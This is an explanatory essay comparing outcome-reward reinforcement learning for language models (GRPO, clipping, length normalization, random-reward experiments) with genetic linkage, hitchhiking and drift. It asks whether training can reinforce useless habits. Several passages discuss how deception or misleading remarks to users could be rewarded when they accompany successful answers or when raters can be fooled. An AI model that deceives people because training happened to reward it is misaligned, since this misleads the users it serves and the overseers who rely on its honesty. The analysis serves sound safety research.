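# Averaging gradients over many rollouts, compared with genetic recombination

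## Linked genes and rewarded rollouts

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempts, and making whatever it did in the better ones more likely. Developers of large language models (programs that write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word) use it to teach mathematics, programming and other tasks whose results a machine can check. The whole attempt often gets a single score of 1 if the final answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. But an attempt may contain thousands of tokens, and some of them will have had no effect on the result. When the answer is right, training can also make a stock phrase, an unneeded check or a misleading remark to the user more likely.

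Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so a useless or even harmful gene variant can spread because it lies on the same chromosome as a useful one. Recombination, the shuffling of chromosomes in sexual reproduction, eventually separates the two. Some writers on AI safety have argued that neural networks largely avoid this problem, because training adjusts each parameter (a number inside the network that helps determine its behavior) individually and averages the adjustments over many varied examples. If they are right, developers have less reason to fear that training will reinforce habits, such as deception, that merely accompany successful behavior.

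### Genes that travel together

A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects some trait, and many genes come in more than one version, called alleles or gene variants. A chromosome is a long molecule of DNA that carries many genes in a fixed order. Animals have chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, the two chromosomes in a pair line up and exchange matching stretches, a process called recombination. The single chromosome that goes into an egg or sperm therefore usually contains stretches from both.

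An exchange seldom separates genes that sit close together on a chromosome, so offspring tend to inherit them together. This tendency is called linkage. Its strength depends on the recombination rate r, the chance that an egg or sperm carries copies of the two genes from different members of the chromosome pair. For close neighbors, r is nearly 0. It rises with distance to a maximum of one half, which is also the value for genes on different chromosomes. In male fruit flies, chromosomes do not cross over at all, so a male passes on each chromosome as he received it.

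Linkage concerns where genes sit. How often two variants actually turn up together in a population is a separate matter, and geneticists measure it with linkage disequilibrium, written D:

D = P(AB) - P(A)P(B)

P(AB) is the share of chromosomes that carry both variant A of one gene and variant B of another. P(A)P(B) is the share that would carry both if the variants were independent. Suppose a researcher counts 100 chromosomes as follows, where a and b are the alternative variants.

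| | B | b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **a** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Here P(AB) is 0.40, P(A) is 0.50 and P(B) is 0.60. If A and B were independent, they would appear together on 30 chromosomes in 100. They appear together on 40, so D = 0.40 - 0.30 = 0.10. D is the covariance of two yes-or-no variables, so it can also be computed for rollouts (complete sampled attempts by a model), where the variables could be whether a rollout used a certain method and whether it contained a certain phrase.

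Despite its name, linkage disequilibrium (D) can be zero for two tightly linked genes. It can also be well above zero for genes on different chromosomes, for instance when the sample mixes two populations and both variants are common in one and rare in the other.

Recombination wears D down at a rate that geneticists have known since 1918. In the next generation a fraction 1 - r of chromosomes carry the two genes as an intact pair, and among these the share with A and B together is still P(AB). The remaining fraction r take one gene from each member of the parent's pair. If the parent's own parents mated at random, those two draws are independent, and the share with both variants is P(A)P(B). Hence

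next P(AB) = (1 - r)P(AB) + r P(A)P(B)

and subtracting P(A)P(B) from both sides leaves next D = (1 - r)D. With r = 0.1, the 0.40 in the table falls to 0.39 and D falls from 0.10 to 0.09. After t generations D is its starting value times (1 - r) to the power t. For genes on different chromosomes it halves every generation, and ten generations leave less than a thousandth of it. For neighbors with r = 0.01 a single halving takes about 69 generations, and with r = 0.0001 about 6,900.

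These figures assume a very large population, random mating and no selection. In small populations, associations arise by chance, and selection can maintain an association when it favors a particular combination. Recombination breaks the association between two variants without changing the frequency of either. In the worked example, the frequency of A stays at 0.50, so a useless variant that has already become common stays common unless something else acts on it.

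Many such variants become common through hitchhiking. A helpful mutation arises on one chromosome that already carries other variants. Each early descendant that inherits the mutation is likely to inherit the nearby variants too, so they spread with it. Meanwhile, recombination puts some copies of the mutation alongside different variants. How common a hitchhiking variant becomes depends on whether the mutation spreads faster than recombination separates the two.

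### One reward for a whole rollout

A language model is trained on prompts, which are texts that set a task. For each prompt, the training program samples a group of rollouts from the current policy, which is the model treated as a probability distribution over what to write next. A checker gives each rollout an outcome reward. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, the group's average reward. For example, if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two of eight rollouts succeed, the baseline is 0.25. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75, and each failure has an advantage of -0.25.

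Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze a common form of this procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example that turns 0.75 and -0.25 into about 1.73 and -0.58. The division rescales the whole group and changes no signs. The core of the update is then a policy-gradient step:

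Δθ = η × (1/G) × Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, Δθ for the change in them, G for the number of rollouts in the group, Aᵢ for the advantage of rollout i, and π(yᵢ | x) for the probability that the policy assigns to rollout yᵢ given prompt x. The gradient, ∇ log π, gives the direction to move each parameter to make that rollout more likely, and η sets the size of the step. The update multiplies each rollout's gradient by its advantage and averages the results over the group. Successful rollouts push the parameters toward making those rollouts more likely, while failed ones push in the direction that makes them less likely. When all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

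The formula gives every token in a rollout the same credit. A rollout's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per token. The same Aᵢ multiplies every term. Suppose that in one of the two successful rollouts the model opens with a phrase about thinking carefully, makes a substitution that makes the equation solvable, checks a case that the problem had already excluded, and gives the right answer. The opening phrase, the substitution and the pointless check all receive a weight of 0.75. A mistake that the model later corrected would receive the same weight. Because the whole text shares one number, we can only learn which part earned it by comparing the rollout with others, such as those that contain the phrase or the substitution but not both.

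Rad and colleagues describe the likeness to natural selection mathematically. They sort rollouts into recurring kinds of solution, called modes, and show that under the averaged update the probabilities of the modes follow a version of the replicator equation. Biologists use that equation to describe competing types in a population, where a type grows when its fitness exceeds the population average and shrinks when it falls short. In training, a mode's average advantage takes the place of its excess fitness. From this they predict that accuracy should rise with an unreliable checker as long as it passes correct solutions more often than incorrect ones, and should fall if it passes incorrect ones more often. When they trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, its accuracy rose on one side of that boundary and fell on the other, as predicted.

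The replicator picture, though, leaves out recombination, the part of biology that matters most for hitchhiking. Each mode in this analysis is indivisible and competes as a whole, like a clone. Rad and colleagues derive from the same equations that among several equally correct modes, the one that starts out most probable ends up with almost all the probability. Any useless habit peculiar to that mode would then rise to fixation, meaning that every rollout would have it. But a real policy chooses token by token, and the same opening phrase can precede many different methods. The clone picture therefore probably exaggerates how tightly habits are bound to methods, and the optimistic argument is that it exaggerates this a great deal.

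### The argument that passengers should be rare

A commenter's forum reply about deception contains the simplest version of the argument. The note that opened the thread had distinguished two ways a model could come to deceive people: it might have long-run goals that deception serves, or training might reward deception directly, as can happen when the reward comes from people the model can fool. The commenter, who professed to be still learning both fields, considered comparing deception to a recessive gene variant, which does harm only in an organism with two copies and can persist because a working partner copy masks it. The commenter then explained why the comparison fails. Pieces of DNA stick together much more closely than a network's parameters do, and selection passes them on in bulk, which is why hitchhiking is so common. The commenter allowed that groups of parameters might also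 move together for a while in training, but probably not often or for long, and admitted to not knowing.

That is a conjecture of a few sentences, and it conflates masking with hitchhiking. Masking happens between two copies of the same gene, whereas hitchhiking happens between different genes on one chromosome, and only hitchhiking involves inheritance in blocks. The reply also contains nothing about rewards or averaging. Other essays on gradient descent (the general method of moving parameters along a gradient, of which the policy-gradient step is one case) cover both, mostly while arguing about something else.

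*Why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent*, an essay on whether networks are likely to develop goal-seeking programs inside them, contrasts this averaging with mutation. A mutation arises at random and then has an animal's entire life to prove useful. A network's update is an average, over a large batch, of the changes that would improve performance on single training examples. One commenter on the essay comes closest to the argument about passengers, saying that updates on which the examples disagree should matter little over a whole training run, while those on which they agree accumulate. In the same way, rollout after rollout pushes the useful substitution in one direction, while the useless phrase gets pushes in both directions that cancel when averaged.

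*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* most plainly draws the hopeful conclusion that gradient descent should be much more efficient than any breeding program at removing unwanted behavior, such as a dog's attacks on strangers. A breeder must wait for a helpful variation to appear, whereas gradient descent adjusts each of a network's weights on each training example. The essay argues for this efficiency but does not measure it. It also acknowledges that training has produced odd side effects, including emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior much more broadly.

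Another comment on the essay about goal-seeking programs points to a weakness that is especially serious for outcome rewards. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write at length before they answer, and training of this kind makes the "single training example" far larger. When a model learns by imitating text, every token has its own target and its own correction. If a rollout of several thousand tokens receives only a single number as its reward, the example is more like a lifetime. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) describes how what an animal learns over its lifetime is lost at death, while differences in reproduction slightly shift the balance of traits. Policy-gradient training loses much less than that, since it computes a separate adjustment for every token choice and keeps the result in the model, but the sign and size of all those adjustments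 still come from the single reward for the whole rollout.

The argument also relies on the claim that training adjusts parameters separately, which needs more care than its defenders usually give it. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, which its author calls a draft, argues strongly that gradient descent changes each parameter in the way that would improve performance even if nothing else changed, whereas a single mutation can introduce a whole working structure. If each parameter changed only in ways that helped on their own, there would be few passengers.

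Each parameter's derivative is calculated with all the others held fixed, but a gradient step moves all the parameters together. *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* shows why this matters with the example of a network that has two identical modules and a component that ruins the output whenever they disagree. A random mutation almost never alters both modules in the same way, so selection leaves them unchanged. Gradient descent changes both at once because, when they agree, the steepest direction moves them in the same way. Since parameters can move together, a pair of parts can't avoid being changed by depending on each other, which is good news for anyone who hopes that training will remove unwanted structures.

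Averaging does not separate parameters that every rollout pushes in the same proportion. Suppose three rollouts push one parameter by +2, -4 and +5, and a second parameter by +1, -2 and +2.5. The averages are +1 and +0.5, so the second parameter moves half as far as the first, as it did in each rollout. More rollouts with the same proportion would not change this. Averaging can separate two parameters only if their pushes vary separately from one rollout to the next. Recombination creates this separate variation among genes, but in training it has to come from how the policy samples its rollouts and how the network represents its choices.

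Gradient descent's ability to compute the right direction may not explain the whole difference between it and evolution. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, studied a very simple evolutionary algorithm in which one parent produces a number of mutated copies and the best of the whole set, parent included, survives. When the mutations are small, the algorithm follows the gradient on average, with a cap on the step size and random noise in each step. So a method with mutation and selection but no sex can move in the same average direction as gradient descent. If each mutation changes many parameters at once, the useless changes in a successful copy are hitchhikers, and in Whitelam's description they would belong to the noise. On that view, the right average direction is not enough, and an optimist also has to show that the noise of real training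 is small and does not build up.

An informal list of differences between evolution and training, from another forum discussion, includes both sex and genetic hitchhiking as things found only in evolution. But sex limits hitchhiking in biology, so a process with neither recombination nor a substitute for it should have more hitchhiking than a sexual population has. The list is therefore right about hitchhiking only if some other part of training limits it as recombination does.

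Other writers have drawn the opposite conclusion from the facts that encourage the optimists. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), contrasts a human genome of about 750 megabytes with a training process that computes a gradient for billions or trillions of parameters on every batch. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the small genome forced evolution to use simple devices, and that a simple way to make creatures that look like good friends is to make creatures that are good friends. Gradient descent, they argue, has room for an enormous number of separate conversational patterns and is under much less pressure to produce real friends. Their argument is about which values training produces, not passengers, but the network's large capacity also matters for a useless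 habit. The network can store the habit apart from the skills it accompanied, which would let training remove it without damaging them, and the network has little need for the space the habit takes up.

None of these writings tests the argument on an actual training run, and most were not written to defend it in this exact form. Together they leave three questions open. The first is what the averaged update would do, with unlimited rollouts, to a habit that makes no difference to success. The second is how much luck alone can push such a habit in finite batches, where a group may hold as few as eight rollouts, and whether those pushes even out or accumulate over thousands of updates. The third is what remains of the argument when nearly every rollout contains the habit, leaving hardly any without it for comparison.

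## Why an inert habit gets no push on average

On average, a useless phrase is as common in failed rollouts as in successful ones, so according to the optimistic argument, the upward and downward pushes on it should cancel. The strongest version of this argument is that they cancel exactly in expectation for any habit that has no effect on success, however crudely the reward spreads credit over the text. This version is correct under a few conditions and has a short proof.

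### The expected update

Suppose that at some point in a rollout the model may or may not produce the habit. Let h be the text up to that point and q the probability that the habit comes next. We use the log-odds, z = log(q / (1 - q)), because z can take any real value. The update depends on the score, which is the derivative of the log-probability of the model's choice with respect to z. The score is 1 - q when the habit appears and -q when it does not. At q = 0.1, for example, a rollout with the habit has a score of 0.9 and a rollout without it has a score of -0.1. The habit appears 10% of the time, so the average score is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (-0.1) = 0.

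Now let s₁ be the success rate of rollouts that continue from h with the habit, and s₀ the success rate of those that continue without it. With a baseline b, the average advantages are s₁ - b and s₀ - b. The average product of advantage and score, before the step size η multiplies it, is

q(1 - q)(s₁ - b) + (1 - q)(-q)(s₀ - b) = q(1 - q)(s₁ - s₀)

The baseline cancels out. If the habit is inert, s₁ equals s₀ and the expected push on z is zero for any q. Rad and colleagues derive the same expression for the choice between a good and a bad solution, with the gap in average advantage in place of the gap in success rates. They describe what happens without a gap as neutral drift.

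The right-hand side is also the linkage disequilibrium D between the habit and success among rollouts that share the text h. If A in the earlier table of 100 chromosomes stands for the habit and B for success, the success rate is 0.8 with the habit and 0.4 without it, and 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) gives the same D of 0.10. The restriction to rollouts that share h matters, since a habit and success can be correlated across all rollouts if both are common after certain openings, just as two gene variants can be correlated in a sample that mixes two populations. The score removes this kind of correlation because its q is the probability of the habit after h.

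The general result behind this calculation is the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved for any policy whose probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters. For a language model, a state s is the text so far and an action a is the next token. If J is the expected reward, then

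∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

where d(s) measures how often the policy reaches state s, and Q(s, a) is the average reward that follows if the model takes action a there and then carries on as usual. The probabilities of all the actions at a state must add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. If every action at some state leads to the same average reward, that state therefore contributes nothing to the gradient. This holds for every parameter in the network, although a parameter that also serves a useful choice elsewhere in the text can still move because of that choice.

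The same fact justifies the baseline. Sutton and colleagues point out that adding any function of the state to Q doesn't change the expected update, though it may change the variance a great deal. In practice nobody knows Q, and an older algorithm, REINFORCE, replaces it with the reward the rollout received. Uniform credit comes from this substitution. The final reward is a very noisy estimate of any one token's Q, but it is right on average.

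### Sampling as random assignment

The model picks each token by a random draw, so a reward for the whole text does not systematically favor whatever the text contained. Once h is fixed, the draw that decides whether the phrase appears is independent of the problem's difficulty and of the model's luck with the later algebra. Randomized medical trials rely on the same independence. Patients who would have recovered anyway are equally likely to end up in either arm, so on average they don't make the drug look better than it is.

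*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the randomized controlled trial as a reinforcement-learning algorithm whose policy picks every action uniformly at random. With several decision stages, it becomes a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial, which randomizes each subject's treatment again at every stage. A rollout has this structure, with one assignment per token. But a language model usually draws tokens with unequal probabilities, which the factor q(1 - q) accounts for. The factor is 0.25 when the habit appears in half the rollouts and about 0.01 when it appears in 99% of them, because a trial with hardly any control group provides little information about the treatment.

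*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) notes that the advantage of one action over another in a given context, a reinforcement learning term, is a heterogeneous treatment effect in causal inference. *Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator* (2025) uses a policy gradient to estimate the effect of a treatment that a coin toss switches on or off at each time step. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025) describes the standard policy gradient as the effect of changing action probabilities when treatment and control can both occur in every state. If the model always produces the habit, the control never occurs, so there is no experiment to measure the habit's effect.

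On this reading, the thousands of other choices in a rollout correspond to the differences between patients. They make any one rollout a poor guide to the value of a phrase, but they do not favor either arm. A reward that credited each step separately would reduce the noise in the push on an inert token, but the average push would be zero either way.

### Phrases that steer

The success rates s₁ and s₀ include the effects of everything the model goes on to write, so a habit can affect success without contributing any reasoning of its own. Suppose that writing "I should check each case" raises the chance that the model does so from 30% to 80%, and that checking raises the success rate from 40% to 70%. Then s₁ is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, and s₀ is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49. The phrase is therefore not inert, and at q = 0.5 the update correctly reinforces it, with an expected push of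 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.04.

A reader of the finished solution could easily miss this, because deleting the phrase afterwards would leave the case check and the answer unchanged. The relevant comparison is between what the model writes from the same point with the phrase and what it writes without it.

Real models have habits of this kind. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5-Math models, which often write code while working through math problems, although nothing runs the code. A slide presentation of the work, also from 2025 and with the same title, includes an attempt to elicit this behavior with the prompt "Let's solve this using Python." If a model writes such a sentence itself, the sentence may well change the method that follows.

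Whether a habit is inert also depends on the rest of the policy. If training later makes the model check every case whether or not it uses the phrase, s₁ and s₀ become equal and the push on the phrase stops. Nothing then pushes the phrase back down, so it can stay as common as it became while it was useful.

### Eight rollouts and 512

Suppose four of the eight rollouts in a group succeed, and a habit with q = 0.5 appears in three of the successes and one of the failures. The baseline is 0.5, so each advantage is 0.5 or -0.5. Each score is also 0.5 or -0.5.

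| | Rollouts | Advantage | Score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Success with the habit** | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Success without it** | 1 | 0.5 | -0.5 | -0.25 |
| **Failure with the habit** | 1 | -0.5 | 0.5 | -0.25 |
| **Failure without it** | 3 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 0.25 |

Six products are 0.25 and two are -0.25. They add up to 1, so the average over the eight rollouts is 0.125. With a step size of 1, the log-odds would rise from 0 to 0.125 and q from 0.50 to about 0.53.

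If the habit is inert, this push is due to chance. Given four successes and four failures, each of the eight products is equally likely to be 0.25 or -0.25. Their average has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25/√8, or about 0.088, so 0.125 is not unusual. An average at least that far from zero, in either direction, occurs in 74 of the 256 equally likely arrangements, or 29%. Every arrangement has an equally likely mirror image, with the habit's presence and absence swapped, that produces an equal push in the opposite direction.

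With 512 rollouts on the same prompt, half of them successful, the standard deviation falls to 0.25/√512, or about 0.011. Compare a choice that the model also makes half the time but that raises success from 40% to 60%. Its expected push is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, which is more than four times the chance spread. In a group of eight, the same 0.05 would be smaller than the spread of 0.088, and a single update could easily favor the useless habit over the useful choice. (A group average that includes the rollout's own reward also shrinks the expected push by a factor of 1 - 1/G, which is 7/8 for a group of eight. For an inert habit this only multiplies zero.)

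The baseline reduces the spread of the push on an inert habit, while the expected push is zero with or without it. In the example, without the baseline, the failures would contribute nothing and each success would contribute 0.5 or -0.5, so the spread in the group of eight would be 0.125 instead of 0.088. When seven of the eight succeed, the spread is 0.165 without the baseline and 0.058 with it.

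In practice this can make a larger difference than you would expect from the equal averages. *Breaking Habits* (2025) compares agents trained on advantages with agents trained on raw action values, and examines how much each relies on features that correlate with reward only because of the agent's own behavior. The agents trained on advantages did well in both the training environment and a changed one used for evaluation, and seemed to rely less on such features. But normalizing the advantages made agents do badly in the changed environment, which is a little worrying because GRPO also normalizes its advantages. The agents were trained in simple simulated environments, so the result may not carry over to language models.

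### Weights that depend on the habit

The baseline cancels only if it is the same whether or not the habit appears. Some algorithms use a second network's prediction of the reward as the baseline. This baseline still cancels if the network's input is only the text before the choice. But suppose the input also includes the phrase, and the network wrongly predicts a reward 0.1 higher when the phrase is there. Rollouts with the phrase then have an average advantage 0.1 lower than the others, and at q = 0.5 an inert phrase gets a steady push of -0.025.

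A more common problem comes from length. The standard form of GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so a habit that adds tokens also changes the rollout's weight. Suppose the model has taken a wrong turn and will almost certainly fail, with an advantage of -0.5. It can stop after 200 tokens or add 20 tokens of padding. Without the division, both versions have an advantage of -0.5 and the padding gets no push. The division gives the longer version only 200/220 of the shorter one's weight, so its -0.5 becomes about -0.455. At q = 0.5 the padding gets a push of about 0.011, as much as a choice that raised success by 4.5 percentage points. On a rollout that is almost certain to succeed, the same padding gets pushed down.

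The net effect on a habit then depends on how often it occurs in each situation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division may partly explain why the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and finds the same flaw in several open-source implementations of PPO, another widely used algorithm. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone, as the calculation predicts. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that when GRPO trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, its incorrect responses tended to be longer than its correct ones. This is weaker evidence, because hard problems could produce long wrong answers even without the weighting.

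*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect minor in GRPO, where positive and negative contributions roughly balance within a step, and more serious in GSPO, a variant that uses the probability of the whole response. The balance is plausible for padding the model adds indiscriminately, but not for padding it adds mostly when it is stuck. The simplest remedy is to drop the division by length. DAPO, another variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead. Twenty extra tokens in a group of eight 200-token rollouts lower the weight by about 1% under DAPO, compared with 9% under GRPO.

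*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also criticizes GRPO for dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives some questions more weight than others. This bias does not push an inert habit up or down, because the habit does not affect the group's rewards and so does not affect their standard deviation.

### Reused rollouts

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so developers often take several update steps on the same batch. After the first step the policy has changed, and the algorithm corrects for this by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. This correction adds no new samples. In the group of eight, the habit still appears in three successes and one failure on the second pass, and the push is again almost 0.125. Ten passes with a step size of 1 would take q from 0.50 to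 about 0.76 because of one chance draw. Fresh rollouts would have been as likely to push the habit down as up.

GRPO limits this effect by clipping. Once a token's ratio has moved more than a set amount from 1, typically 0.2, contributions that would move it further no longer affect the update. In the example, q would stop rising soon after it passed 0.6.

Clipping, however, can introduce a bias. Suppose the ratio for a token has reached 1.3, which is above the upper limit, and its advantage is equally likely to be positive or negative. Clipping removes the gradient when the advantage is positive but keeps it when the advantage is negative, so the average push is downward. When the ratio is below the lower limit of 0.8, the average push is upward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) derives this for rewards that carry no information. The expected gradient is zero while the ratio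 is within the limits, as it always is on the first step after sampling. Outside the limits, the gradient can point back toward them.

### Coin-toss rewards as a test

Training with random rewards severely tests the zero-push result, because it makes every habit inert, even those that really help: no habit affects the reward. No habit should then become systematically more or less common. Yet when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Under spurious rewards, a category that includes random ones, the share of solutions that reasoned in code rose from 65% to over 90%.

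Shao and colleagues blame clipping for the way training on random rewards favors code. The slides for *Spurious Rewards* note that random rewards penalize code as often as they reward it, so the effect can't arise just because most rollouts contain code. Clipping seems to treat common tokens differently from rare ones. If a token has a probability of 0.85, an upper limit 20% above that is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can take effect, and it pushes the token's probability up.

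This reasoning leaves out the alternatives to the token. Suppose the only alternative is to omit the habit, and omission has a probability of 0.15. The limits on that choice are then 0.12 and 0.18. If the habit's probability rises above 0.88, the probability of omission falls below 0.12, and clipping pushes the habit back down. For a yes-or-no habit, clipping therefore pulls toward the old policy from both sides, and it is not obvious why a common habit should keep becoming more common.

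The experiments on clipping disagree as well. According to the slides, results without clipping were more erratic and improved little or not at all on average. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with random rewards and found that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. But under random rewards the ordinary part averages to zero, while the clipping part may not, so a small bias could still matter over many steps. Their training runs are therefore better evidence against clipping as the cause than this calculation is.

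*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, treats the question as open. The gains did not carry over to Llama or OLMo2 models, and they largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems. Some of the improvement may come from memorization, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct about 55% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama3.1-8B could reconstruct only about 4%.

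Part of the answer may be that the average push is zero for the log-odds but not for the probability q, which does not respond evenly to equal steps up and down. If q is 0.9 and the log-odds are equally likely to move up or down by 0.5, q becomes either 0.937 or 0.845, and the average is 0.891. Random pushes tend to make a lopsided choice slightly less lopsided. Chen and colleagues prove a related result about entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. Without clipping, random rewards raise the expected entropy of a two-way choice when one option has a probability above about 0.82, and lower it when the choice is more balanced. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which random rewards on a broad range of prompts raised entropy and destroyed much of what the model could do.

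Individual runs can also end up far from the average. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, gave random rewards to versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of its original training and tested them on arithmetic problems. One version started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, but four of them accounted for most of the gain, ending between 59% and 77.5%. A model that starts so low has much more room to rise than to fall, so even pushes that cancel out may raise its average accuracy. Across the twelve versions from the later stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

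## Chance associations left by a finite batch

In any one batch, a habit that has no effect on success will usually be slightly more or less common among the successful rollouts than among the failed ones, and the update reinforces or suppresses it just as it would if the effect were real. These chance changes average zero, but they can still add up to a large change in the habit's frequency because each update starts where the previous one stopped.

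The size of the push equals the linkage disequilibrium (D) between the habit and success in that sample. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, P(AB) was 3/8 and P(A)P(B) was 1/4, so D was 0.125, the same as the push. Training uses only the batches the model happens to sample, not the average over all possible batches.

### How far an inert habit wanders

Let s be the success rate. For an inert habit, the advantage and the score are independent, so their product has a mean of 0 and a variance of s(1 - s) × q(1 - q). Averaging over N rollouts divides the variance by N, and the step size multiplies it by η². If every update uses fresh rollouts, the pushes are uncorrelated and their variances add up. After T updates, the standard deviation of the habit's log-odds is therefore about

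η × √(s(1 - s) q(1 - q)) × √(T/N)

With s and q both at 0.5, this is 0.25 × η × √(T/N). For eight rollouts per update and a step size of 1, the spread grows from the earlier 0.088 after one update to 0.88 after a hundred. A rise of 0.88 takes q from 0.50 to 0.71, and an equal fall takes it to 0.29. About a third of training runs would end outside that range, although the habit does nothing. With 512 rollouts per update, the spread after a hundred updates is 0.11, which corresponds to values of q between 0.47 and 0.53. (The formula slightly overstates long walks, because the pushes weaken as q moves away from 0.5.)

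The spread therefore grows only with the square root of the number of updates, T. A useful choice's log-odds change in proportion to T, because its updates mostly point in the same direction. If a choice raises success by Δ, its log-odds rise by about ηT × q(1 - q) × Δ, so a fair comparison holds ηT fixed to keep useful learning the same. The inert habit's spread is then 0.25 × ηT/√(TN), which depends only on the total number of rollouts, TN.

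Suppose ηT is 20 and a useful choice raises the success rate from 40% to 60%. The probability of making that choice then rises from 0.50 to about 0.72 in every row of this table.

| Updates (T) | Rollouts per update (N) | Step size (η) | Total rollouts (TN) | Spread of an inert habit's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 160 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 64 | 1 | 1,280 | 0.14 |
| 160 | 8 | 1/8 | 1,280 | 0.14 |
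| 160 | 64 | 1/8 | 10,240 | 0.05 |

The second and third rows match, so using eight times as many rollouts per update has the same effect as making eight times as many updates with steps an eighth as large. A large batch is therefore no better at separating useless habits from useful ones than a small batch with a small step, which does the same averaging over successive updates.

Dividing the useful choice's gain by the inert habit's spread gives Δ√(TN), because the step size cancels out. For a choice worth 20 percentage points, the gain equals the spread after 25 rollouts, while a choice worth one point needs 10,000. Until then, what happens to the choice depends mostly on chance. Population geneticists call a variant "effectively neutral" when its advantage is similarly too small for selection to act on reliably.

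### Which rollouts count

The more widely a model uses a habit, the more rollouts affect it. Chen and colleagues trained with a batch size of 128 and groups of 16. If the batch size refers to prompts, as it usually does, each update averages 2,048 rollouts, and 300 updates use 614,400. All of these can affect a stock phrase that can appear on any problem. The useful choice worth 20 points would then gain about 157 times the spread in the inert phrase's gain, so chance hardly matters.

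A habit specific to one problem is averaged over far fewer rollouts. In twenty passes through a training set, with 16 rollouts each time, the model attempts the problem 320 times, and the ratio is 3.6 instead of 157. The optimistic argument is therefore weaker for local habits, such as an odd detour the model takes on a single type of question, than for general ones.

A model also has a great many habits. Suppose 1,000 of them are inert and independent, each starting at q = 0.5 with a spread of 0.14 in log-odds. The one that rises most by chance will typically end about 3.2 spreads above its starting point, at q = 0.61. Anyone who compares the model before and after training and picks out the phrase that grew most will find a habit like this, and may well invent a reason for its growth.

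All of this assumes plain gradient steps on a single isolated choice. Most developers use Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If a parameter receives only noise, a larger batch shrinks its gradient and the divisor equally, so the parameter drifts randomly as far as before. Useful parameters take larger steps because noise makes up less of their gradients, so the developer can get the same learning with a smaller step size. The TN result still holds with this smaller step size until the useful gradients are mostly signal. After that, adding rollouts to each update stops helping, but making more, smaller updates still helps.

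A real habit is also affected by the other tokens in the rollout. The same reward multiplies the scores of thousands of them, and some of the resulting updates change the habit through shared parameters. The true spread could easily be several times what the formula gives.

### Genetic drift

Biologists call this kind of wandering genetic drift and usually describe it with the Wright-Fisher model, named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. In this model, every generation has M chromosomes, and each new chromosome is a copy of one drawn at random from the previous generation. If a neutral variant has frequency x, its number of copies in the next generation follows a binomial distribution, so its new frequency has mean x and variance x(1 - x)/M.

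With 100 chromosomes and x = 0.5, the frequency typically shifts by 0.05 in a generation. It eventually reaches 0 or 1 and stays there, because no copies of the other variant are left to draw. The expected frequency never changes, so the chance that a neutral variant eventually takes over equals its present frequency. A new neutral mutation on one chromosome out of 100 has a 1% chance of taking over. From x = 0.5, one variant or the other takes over after about 1.39M generations on average, where M is the number of chromosomes, or 139 generations in this population.

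Computer scientists have studied the same process in estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which look rather more like the training of a policy. Such an algorithm searches for a good string of bits by keeping a probability for each bit. It samples a number of strings, keeps the best μ of them, and moves each bit's probability toward its share among those:

new q = (1 - ρ) × q + ρ × (share of the kept strings in which the bit is 1)

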